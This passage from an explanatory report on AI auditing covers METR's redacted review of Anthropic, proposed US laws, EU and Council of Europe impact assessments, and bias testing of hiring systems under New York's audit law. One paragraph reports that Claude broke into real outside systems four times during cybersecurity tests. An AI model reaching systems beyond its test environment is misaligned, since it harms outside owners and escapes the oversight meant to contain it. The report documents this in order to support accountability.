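Anthropic then gave METR much more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The six evaluators could publish without facing a veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the conclusions depended on it.

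METR used that right in November, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted report still includes METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

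Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took eleven weeks, about fifteen staff interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The work was close to a Level 2 audit in its length and its access to staff and internal data, but it covered a narrower question.

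It also showed how an accurate public statement can mislead. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

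The difference mattered because Anthropic had set thresholds for how much AI could automate its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Preparing for the outside reviewers also exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and had found three break-ins to real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff, while assembling files to share with METR, discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts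 and found no others as serious.

### Objections to outside review

One objection to outside reviewers is that sharing a company's secrets with them gives thieves another place to steal those secrets from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models, and that in May other attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

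Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or on monitored company devices, so that fewer secrets leak. Companies planning a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. The employer could let its reviewers read applications only on its own computers. These measures protect secrets reasonably well, but they don't help the public when a company redacts too much.

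Outside review also takes time. METR's October review assessed risks as of a date about three months earlier, so it couldn't have affected any release in July. A company can shorten the wait by having auditors examine slow-changing matters early, such as who may approve a release and what happens to complaints. Tests of the final version still have to come at the end, so the employer should set its launch date after it knows how long they will take.

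A third difficulty is the shortage of qualified people. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

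METR's refusal of payment doesn't answer this objection, because an unpaid reviewer can still be reluctant to upset a friend or lose access. Its October criticisms are better evidence of independence, since it published them while Anthropic could still have vetoed the review. But readers can't know what a reviewer decided not to write. The employer should find independent reviewers more easily, because many more people can examine a hiring process than an advanced AI model, and few of them will know the employer's staff.

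The most troubling objection is that a review can create false confidence. In October, the headline "METR agrees that the risk is low" would have been true but would have left out both the main reason and the criticism. Applicants who read that an expert has checked the employer's system may be less likely to appeal a bad rejection.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems, because the claims are too vague and nobody has a settled way to test them. She wants outside investigators to gather new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations, so she is also asking for scrutiny of her own work.

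Her argument is weaker for hiring, where an auditor can count rejections and compare them between groups. But publishing the evidence is a good remedy there too. If the employer's reviewers report that only three of the 200 rejections they examined involved applicants over sixty, a reader can see how little the reviewers know about that group.

### Standards bodies and proposed laws

In most places anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They base their proposal on the board that oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The government would have final approval of the standards, which would make it harder for AI companies to write easy ones.

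The debate had become urgent by September 2026, after several companies' models had misbehaved in tests and real use. Cotra agreed that the industry would probably need shared technical standards, enforced uniformly, but argued that nobody yet knew enough about companies' current practices to write them. A standards body founded too early might adopt those practices as its standards. A sensible first task for the body would be to make companies describe their tests and safeguards in enough detail for others to repeat them.

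Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Voluntary promises like this one let a company choose its own reviewer, so it can pick a weak one.

Legislation could change this. As of December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

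- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Of these, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to separate evaluators from the companies they examine, because companies would no longer choose their own evaluators.

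Anthropic had also circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Without licensing, it would be harder to keep out evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly.

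All of these proposals concern the most advanced AI models, so even if one passes, the employer will probably still have to find its own reviewers for its hiring system.

### A short test of independence

Anyone judging a review can ask six questions about the person or organisation that did it:

1. Who chose the reviewer, and can they replace the reviewer after a bad finding?
2. Does the reviewer earn less, now or later, if the system isn't released?
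3. Does the reviewer have friends, former colleagues or a likely next job among the people under review?
4. Can the reviewer demand records that the company didn't offer?
5. Can the reviewer publish without permission, or at least disclose that the company removed something?
6. What has the company changed or delayed because of this reviewer?

Suppose the employer's directors hired the outside expert for a fixed fee and let her see any record and publish her findings, but she used to work for the supplier. That is a bad answer to the third question, but her review can still be useful. If she reports that the system treats older applicants fairly, the employer should ask someone else to check. The employer should take her more seriously if she reports that it rejects too many of them, because her old job gave her more to lose by saying so.

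## Assessing the effects on people and society

A social impact assessment predicts how an AI system will affect people's lives, including those of people who never use it. Reviewers start with the decision the system will take over and look at other ways of making it. They then find and consult the people affected, rate each harm, choose remedies, and record what harm will remain and who accepts it. They should begin early, because an employer that consults people after signing a contract can act on much less of what they say.

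### The decision and the alternatives

"Using AI in recruitment" is too vague to assess. The hypothetical employer proposes to send up to 10,000 rejections a year, most without a recruiter reading the application. Reviewers given this description can ask why recruiters can't read the applications.

At four minutes each, 10,000 applications would take about 670 hours, less than half of a full-time recruiter's year. At ten minutes each, they would take roughly the whole year. Doing without the system might therefore cost one salary, which the employer should compare with the price of the system, its reviews and the time recruiters spend on holds. The employer could also use the system only to fast-track strong applicants and have people make all the rejections.

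The alternatives also cause harm. Tired recruiters reject people for bad reasons too, so the employer should re-examine a sample of its past rejections before assuming that recruiters would make fewer than 500 bad rejections in 10,000.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, recommends asking about alternatives to AI at both the start and the end of an assessment. By the end, the assessors know what the remedies cost, and a system that first looked cheaper than a recruiter may no longer be cheaper.

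### Finding and consulting the people affected

The applicants and recruiters affected by a hiring system are easy to identify. To find the other people it affects, reviewers can ask who else a rejection affects, who changes their behaviour because the system exists, and who is missing from its data.

People missing from the data can be the ones who most need attention. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe their organisation's audit of a Latin American system that scored children for risk every month, using a dataset of 3.9 million children. Many migrant children had no national identification number, so they were probably underrepresented in the records. The developers had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the model's training and testing, but the system still scored them.

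The employer could consult former applicants, a disability charity, a trade union and advisers at the local job centre. It should pay people for their time and show them the real form and a real rejection letter, because people asked about AI in general will mostly give general answers. It should also ask whether they would prefer the employer not to use the system at all.

Suppose these conversations confirm two harms that the employer had listed in its table without evidence. Blind testers can't get past the third page of the online form because their screen readers can't identify the upload button. A job-centre adviser says her older clients have heard that "the computer" rejects people over fifty, so they tell each other not to bother applying.

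### Rating the two harms

The reviewers should describe how bad each harm is, how many people it reaches, how likely it is and whether anyone can undo it:

| | Blind applicants can't finish the form | Older jobseekers don't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Very high: they lose any chance of the job | Medium: most apply elsewhere, but some stop looking |
| People affected | About 30 a year, according to the charity | Unknown, perhaps several hundred a year |
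| Likelihood | Almost certain for a blind applicant | High, according to the adviser, but nobody has counted |
| Reversibility | The form takes a week to fix, but the jobs people missed are gone | Publicity may slowly bring people back |

Many organisations would score each harm for severity and likelihood and multiply the two. Suppose the employer scores both from 1 to 4. The harm to blind applicants gets 4 for severity but only 1 for likelihood, because very few applicants are blind, so it scores 4 overall. The harm to older jobseekers scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the employer deals with it first.

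This ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If "very high" were scored as 10 instead of 4, the harm to blind applicants would rank higher, by 10 to 6. The ranking also depends on whose likelihood of harm the employer uses. The form is very unlikely to shut out an applicant chosen at random, but it is almost certain to shut out a blind one, which would make the score 4 × 4 = 16. A harm that falls on a few people looks unlikely if the assessors average it over everyone.

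Multiplying is also risky when the harm can't be undone. For example, the supplier might leak medical details from people's applications, and the likelihood of such a rare event is mostly a guess. If the employer guesses 1 in 1,000 and the truth is 1 in 100, the score is ten times too low. If the harm were reversible, the employer could notice its mistake after launch and repair the damage, but it can't recall leaked records.

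Mantelero, a law professor, prefers rating impacts on a scale from low to very high rather than with exact numbers. He opposes averaging across rights because one right can't compensate for another. For example, better privacy for every applicant would not make up for excluding blind applicants. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), an advice note for researchers seeking EU funding, applies this approach. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the note's method rates the impact on each right separately, based on likelihood, the number of people affected, severity and the difficulty of repair, and never turns the result into a number.

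Some assessors want a numerical score. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes FRIAct, a tool that combines severity and probability into a score for each right. In an example from MediaLaws (2025), the effect on human dignity has an intensity of 10 and a repair effort of 2. The tool averages these to get a severity of 6, then multiplies that by a probability of 1. At the same probability, a trivial harm that was almost impossible to repair, with an intensity of 2 and a repair effort of 10, would get the same score.

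Numerical scores are quick to assign and require assessors to be explicit, whereas two people can both write "high" and mean different things. Multiplying the scores works reasonably well for frequent, small and reversible harms, such as confusing sentences in a letter. The employer could multiply scores for those harms, but send every irreversible or very severe harm to its directors, however unlikely it seems.

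### Remedies and the harm that remains

The employer can fix the form, have blind people test it again before launch, and accept applications by email or phone in the meantime. Nobody has tested the form with speech-recognition software, which some people use because they can't type, so some harm may remain.

The older jobseekers are harder to help. The employer could promise in its advertisements that a recruiter will read any application on request. If 2,000 people asked, reading their applications at ten minutes each would take about 330 hours, so the employer has to budget for that time or the promise will be false. Some people still won't apply. Having recruiters make all the rejections would do more to persuade them, which is a reason to reconsider the alternatives.

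The assessment should name the person who accepts the remaining harm and give their reasons. That person should be able to delay the launch and pay for more remedies, which usually rules out the project manager. If a director accepts that a few disabled people will struggle with the form, those people bear the harm, so the record should also say whether the people consulted thought it was acceptable.

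### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to do a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page lists what it must contain:

- how the organisation will use the system in its own processes
- how long and how often it will use it
- which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
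- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm happens, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain

Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out this assessment for most kinds of high-risk system. Systems used in critical infrastructure are an exception. Banks and other companies must also carry one out if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance.

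The hypothetical employer probably doesn't have to do the assessment, because it is a private company and hiring its own staff isn't a public service. A public hospital using the same software would have to. The effect on a rejected applicant is much the same in both cases, so the employer should do the assessment anyway.

An organisation required to do the assessment must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It must update the information when it considers something has changed. It may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the system's provider. The employer's two problems show the limits of reuse, because a provider can't know what older people in one town tell each other about the employer.

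The assessment may also build on the one that data protection law already requires. That assessment is supposed to cover rights other than data protection, but Rijo, citing Mantelero's note, reports that they rarely get much attention in practice.

The duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights applies from 2 December 2027, now that the postponement the European Commission proposed in 2025 has become law. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026) invites comments until 15 January 2027 on the questionnaire that organisations will have to fill in.

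### A voluntary alternative

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* is a voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, approved the method in February 2025 and supporting materials a year later.

BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* describes the four parts of HUDERIA. Assessors analyse the risks in context, consult the people who may be affected, rate the harms, and write a plan to prevent or reduce them. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a hiring system that turns out to be biased against certain groups. The plan might then be to adjust the algorithm or add human checks.

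| | Article 27 | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on some organisations | None |
| Consultation | Not among the required contents | A separate part of the method |
| Rating harms | Must identify specific risks, but no set scale | Uses scale, scope, probability and reversibility |
| Remedies | Human oversight, and what to do if harm happens | A plan to prevent or reduce harm |
| Who receives the result | The regulator | Whoever the organisation chooses |
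| Updates | When the organisation considers that something has changed | Regular reassessment |

The employer could satisfy Article 27's list without speaking to any applicants, but it would still have no evidence about either of its two problems. HUDERIA is the better guide to carrying out an assessment, but nobody has to follow it or show the result to a regulator. An organisation that must complete the EU assessment can use HUDERIA to investigate and then put its findings into the EU's questionnaire.

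### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The best-documented trial of this kind of assessment took place at Stanford University, which withheld research funding until the review was complete. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

Researchers sent a short statement with each grant application, covering risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In early statements, they tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore began asking applicants what researchers in their field should do about each risk, and how their own project's design put that into practice.

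The funding programme chose the proposals it wanted to support and passed them to the review. At least two panel members read each one, one from a field close to the project and one with a different perspective. They wrote comments and privately rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the whole panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. The panel cleared some proposals straight away and asked the researchers behind others to respond, sometimes more than once. The programme kept the final decision on funding.

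The panel asked for a response from the researchers on all six large projects and on 10 of the 35 small ones. On 26 of the small projects, panel members raised an ethical issue that the researchers hadn't mentioned. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the tutors would learn from, whether they would replace teachers, and whether they would neglect the students most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with diverse groups of students.

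Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. The panel accepted the team's promise to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. This is a much weaker remedy, since an oppressive employer can ignore the papers.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and all of them were willing to go through the review again, though some only if they had to. Of all respondents, 58% said that the review had influenced their project's design, compared with 67% (four of six) of those whose projects the panel had sent back. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers named a specific change they had made. One team was considering making privacy the main question of its research. Another researcher had already collected the data, so couldn't act on the panel's advice.

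The survey also found that 73% thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, but the study didn't measure whether it had made harm less likely. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because of the review. Many projects were also at too early a stage to have affected anyone. Checking a few years later whether the tutors had a teacher in the room would be a good start on measuring the review's effects.

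### When stopping is not an option

Critics of consultation say it becomes a formality when the organisation has already decided to go ahead. People give up their evenings to explain why a system worries them, and the organisation then cites their attendance as evidence of public support. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed a model for detecting welfare fraud, but the city piloted it anyway.

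Stanford's results could support this criticism. The panel approved all 41 proposals, which may mean that it improved every weak one or that it was never likely to refuse any, and the study doesn't show which. The review also had not yet included people from the communities that the research might affect.

Defenders of consultation reply that it can change a project's design even if it can't stop the project. The AI tutors are one example. The employer's form is another, because the blind testers would improve it whether or not they had a veto.

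This reply works when the harm comes from how a system is built. It doesn't help people who object to the system's existence, such as an applicant who thinks no one should lose a job opportunity without a person reading their application. A better upload button wouldn't address her objection. Consulting people is still worthwhile when stopping the system isn't an option, but the organisation shouldn't present the consultation as consent.

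The employer can make stopping a real option by consulting people before it signs the contract and by writing down, before the consultation, what would make it abandon the plan. Partnership on AI's *Supporting Corporate Responsibilities with Emerging AI Technologies* (2022) describes a company whose ethics review could end a project, and which used the review to explain to investors why it had ended one. If the employer has already decided to go ahead, it should say so in the invitation, so that people can decide whether to spend an evening discussing smaller changes, such as the design of a form. Afterwards, it should tell them which of their suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others.

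### Measuring what happens to people

All of these assessments are predictions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluators spend too much effort on models and should measure what happens to the people a system scores, flags or advises.

An audit of a child-welfare system shows how a high overall score can hide missed cases. The system's developers reported a score of 0.94 for how well the model ranked children by risk, where 1 is perfect. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the system missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

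Even separation was a poor measure of harm, because many mistreated children never enter a separation programme. The developers had chosen it because it was the easiest outcome to predict. The hiring model could have the same flaw if it were trained to predict whom recruiters hired in the past instead of who would do the job well.

Wilder and Zhou (2025) similarly argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that academic researchers in the field treat deployment as the final step and often don't check rigorously whether a deployed system helped anyone.

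Outcomes can be measured only after somebody has experienced them, so measuring them is a poor way to discover an irreversible harm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also acknowledge that data on outcomes often doesn't exist, since developers have little reason to collect it. Their own audit relied partly on looking inside the model, and found that it gave heavy weight to facts too rare to estimate reliably. They work for an organisation that audits systems in use, so they have an interest in the answer, but the case of the missed children is persuasive without their general argument.

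The employer needs both kinds of evidence. It should find the broken upload button before launch, but only real use will show whether older people start applying again. For each harm in its assessment, it can write down in advance what it expects to happen, how it will check, and what it will do if the prediction is wrong. For example, it could expect nine in ten of the charity's blind clients who start the form to finish it, ask the charity for the figures every three months, and go back to taking applications by email if the proportion is lower.

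## Testing for bias

A bias test compares how a system treats different groups of people. The hypothetical employer already has its supplier's figures for men and women, but a supplier can pick a flattering measure, leave out applicants it knows little about, or mix in results from other companies. The employer should find out how the supplier calculated the figures before relying on them, and run its own tests.

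### Five measures

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who go forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 60% of men and 45% of women go forward, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. To calculate it, the employer only needs to know who applied, who went forward and which group they belong to.

Other measures separate right rejections from wrong ones, so someone has to judge which applicants were qualified. In statistics, a "positive" is what a system looks for. The employer's system looks for applicants to reject, so a *false positive* is a qualified applicant whom it rejects.

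| Measure | Formula for one group | What a bad figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Applicants who go forward ÷ all applicants | Few people in the group get through, for good reasons or bad ones |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | The group gets through less often than another |
| False positive rate | Qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants | Being qualified gives people in this group little protection |
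| False discovery rate | Qualified applicants rejected ÷ all applicants rejected | Many of the group's rejections are wrong |
| False positive share | Qualified applicants rejected ÷ all applicants | Wrong rejections fall on a large part of the group |

The supplier's claim that 95% of rejections are correct amounts to a false discovery rate of 5% across all applicants. A qualified applicant can't work out her risk of being wrongly rejected from this figure alone, because that risk also depends on how many qualified people applied. The 500 mistaken rejections would affect one in twenty qualified applicants if there were 10,000 of them, but half if there were only 1,000.

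### The four-fifths rule

US enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact" on a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that this threshold is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.7 is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a system with a ratio of 0.85 may still discriminate.

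The rule works badly when nearly everyone gets through. If 98% of younger applicants and 90% of older ones go forward, the impact ratio is 0.92, which looks fine. But the system rejects 10% of older applicants and only 2% of younger ones, so an older applicant is five times as likely to be rejected.

The rule also takes no account of how many people applied. If five of ten men and three of ten women go forward, the ratio is 0.6, but one or two different decisions would have changed it completely. A confidence interval shows how much luck could matter. For a ratio *r* between groups with selection rates *s* and numbers of applicants *n*, an approximate 95% interval runs between

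$$r \times e^{-1.96k} \quad\text{and}\quad r \times e^{1.96k}, \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{1-s_A}{n_A s_A} + \frac{1-s_B}{n_B s_B}}$$

If the system selects 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 420 of 1,000 in group B, the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.92. If it selects 50 of 100 and 42 of 100, the ratio is the same but the interval runs from 0.62 to 1.14, so the test can't show which group the system favours.

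*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) counts adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant, meaning too large for luck to be a likely explanation. This guards against false accusations but makes bias against small groups easy to miss. With only twelve blind applicants, for example, almost any system would show no significant difference.

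### Why the measures conflict

A system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, even when the calculations are correct. Suppose the *base rate* of unqualified applicants is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the system rejects are unqualified (its *precision*), and it lets through 40% of the unqualified applicants (its miss rate). But it wrongly rejects about 17% of the qualified applicants in group A, compared with about 4% in group B.

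| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unqualified applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 180 | 60 |
| Qualified but rejected | 120 | 40 |
| False discovery rate | 120/300 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 120/700 = 17.1% | 40/900 = 4.4% |
| False positive share | 120/1,000 = 12% | 40/1,000 = 4% |
| Selection rate | 700/1,000 = 70% | 900/1,000 = 90% |

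The supplier could truthfully say that a rejection is equally reliable whichever group the applicant belongs to, even though qualified applicants from group A were almost four times as likely to be rejected as qualified applicants from group B. The impact ratio for group A is 70/90, or 0.78, so the system also fails the four-fifths rule.

The unequal false positive rates follow from the other numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *p* the precision, the system rejects a share *b*(1 − *m*) of the group correctly. For every *p* correct rejections it makes 1 − *p* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong rejections by the qualified share of the group, 1 − *b*, gives

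$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-p}{p} \times (1-m)$$

With *p* and *m* fixed, the false positive rate depends only on the base rate and rises with it. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the system never rejects a qualified person, but real hiring systems rarely meet either condition.

The employer could lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4% by rejecting fewer of its members, but either the precision or the share of unqualified applicants missed would also have to change. If the precision stayed at 60%, the system could reject only about 78 people in group A, 47 of them unqualified. It would then miss 84% of the group's unqualified applicants while still missing 40% of group B's.

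Base rates can also be wrong. If the 30% comes from past recruiters who judged group A too harshly, some of the 300 people labeled unqualified were qualified. Every measure that depends on knowing who was qualified then inherits the recruiters' bias.

### Choosing a measure before seeing the results

The choice of bias measure should depend on which wrong matters most and what the reviewers can find out. For a fraud model like the one Amsterdam tried on welfare claims, the false positive share shows how much needless investigation falls on a group as a whole. For hiring, the best measure of unfairness is usually the false positive rate, with rejection counted as the positive result, because qualified applicants who were rejected have the strongest complaint.

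The false positive rate takes the most work to estimate. The employer can estimate the false discovery rate and the false positive share by re-reading a sample of rejections. For the false positive rate, it must also re-read applications that went forward, to learn how many applicants were qualified in total. The recruiters who re-read the applications shouldn't see the system's decision or, as far as possible, the applicant's group.

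The impact ratio requires only the selection rate for each group, so the employer can calculate it for every job. But it can't show whether a gap comes from bias or from different qualifications. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a system is fair, either. If a system chose the best half of the male applicants and a random half of the female applicants, the ratio would be 1, but many qualified women would lose out to less qualified women.

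The employer could therefore use impact ratios for every job to detect possible bias, and false positive rates on a sample to find the cause. Before anyone runs the tests, it should write down this plan, the groups it will compare, and how it will respond to a bad result. For example, recruiters might take over all rejection decisions for any job with a ratio below 0.8, and someone might investigate any ratio between 0.8 and 0.9.

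Without a written plan, a team can keep testing until it gets a favorable result. Five measures, eight groups and two possible cut-off scores give about 80 results, and at least a few will probably look good. Gerchick and colleagues mention research on "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that produce better-looking figures. People can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because it is easy to justify a measure that gives a reassuring result.

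### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants don't give their race, sex or age, and auditors usually exclude these applicants. In the earlier example, the employer selected 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 420 of 1,000 in group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.84. Suppose another 300 people applied without stating their group, and 60 of them were selected. If all 300 belong to group B, its selection rate is 480/1,300, or 36.9%, and the ratio falls to 0.74.

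If they all belong to group A, the ratio rises to 0.975. In the worst case for group B, the 60 successful people belong to A and the 240 rejected people belong to B, and the ratio falls to 0.64. None of these extremes is likely, but they show that the original 0.84 was much less certain than it looked, even before accounting for chance.

Only 20% of the applicants whose group is unknown went forward, compared with 46% of the others, so those with missing data can't be a random selection of applicants. Perhaps the mobile version of the form skips the questions about race and sex and also loses attachments. The employer should look for a cause like this before deciding how to treat the missing data.

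It can also reduce the gap by explaining why it asks, keeping the answers away from the hiring model and the recruiters, and contacting a random sample of the people who left the questions blank. Some people will still refuse, often because they fear the answer will count against them. The report should then give the range of possible ratios next to the main figure.

### What New York City's bias audits left out

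New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* produced the largest public collection of bias tests on hiring systems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It does not have to cover age or disability. The law itself does not prohibit an employer from using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3, as long as the employer publishes the figure.

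Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no central list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and copying figures out of tables. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the old results.

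They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The other 98% didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool "substantially assists" a decision and so needs an audit. When a company has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is disobeying the law or exempt from it, a problem that gave an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), its name.

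Of the published audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a selection rate below four-fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The audits had several weaknesses that make even the good results hard to trust:

- *Missing people.* In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. When the researchers assumed that all the missing people could belong to any one group, and that all or none of them were selected, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else.
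- *Pooled data.* The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers and different jobs. An employer can publish an audit that contains few of its own applicants, or none. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of the same vendor's tools that seemed to share some results.
- *Test data.* If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use "test data", which the law defines only as data that isn't historical. About 16% of the reports did. One audit filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.
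- *The wrong cut-off.* For tools that score people, the law compares how many in each group score above the median. An employer may interview only the top 10%. Two equally large groups could each have half their members above the median while 12% of one and 8% of the other reach the top tenth, a ratio of 0.67.

The audit with random scores shows that a document can satisfy someone's idea of the rules while containing no information about the tool. Someone can produce such a document without intending to deceive anyone, so deliberately falsified audit data calls for different protections.

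Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring technology, and all six acknowledge that they probably missed some audits. But their data and code are public, and most of the weaknesses are visible in the audits themselves. The invented employer can avoid these weaknesses by using its own applicants and real cut-off score, and by publishing the system's version, the dates of the data and the number of people whose group it doesn't know.

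### How the city enforced the law

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144. The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems for the same companies. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right agency.

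Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. One test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which does many of these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

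The comparison shows that two teams of officials can read the same documents and reach very different conclusions if only one of them has a thorough checklist. The city hadn't used its own investigation workbook or asked its technology office for help. All 32 companies in the comparison had published an audit, so it can't show how many others should have published one and didn't.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain, or to set up a process to find violations that nobody has complained about. That is a serious gap, because a rejected applicant can't tell from her own rejection that the system turns down her group more often.

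Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Reports of a penalty under Local Law 144 were still hard to find in November 2026.

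Illinois and Connecticut don't require employers to publish bias audits, but employers in both states still have good reason to test for bias. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias.

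### Testing each job separately

Pooled figures can hide a biased job. Suppose the invented employer is hiring for its warehouse and its clinic:

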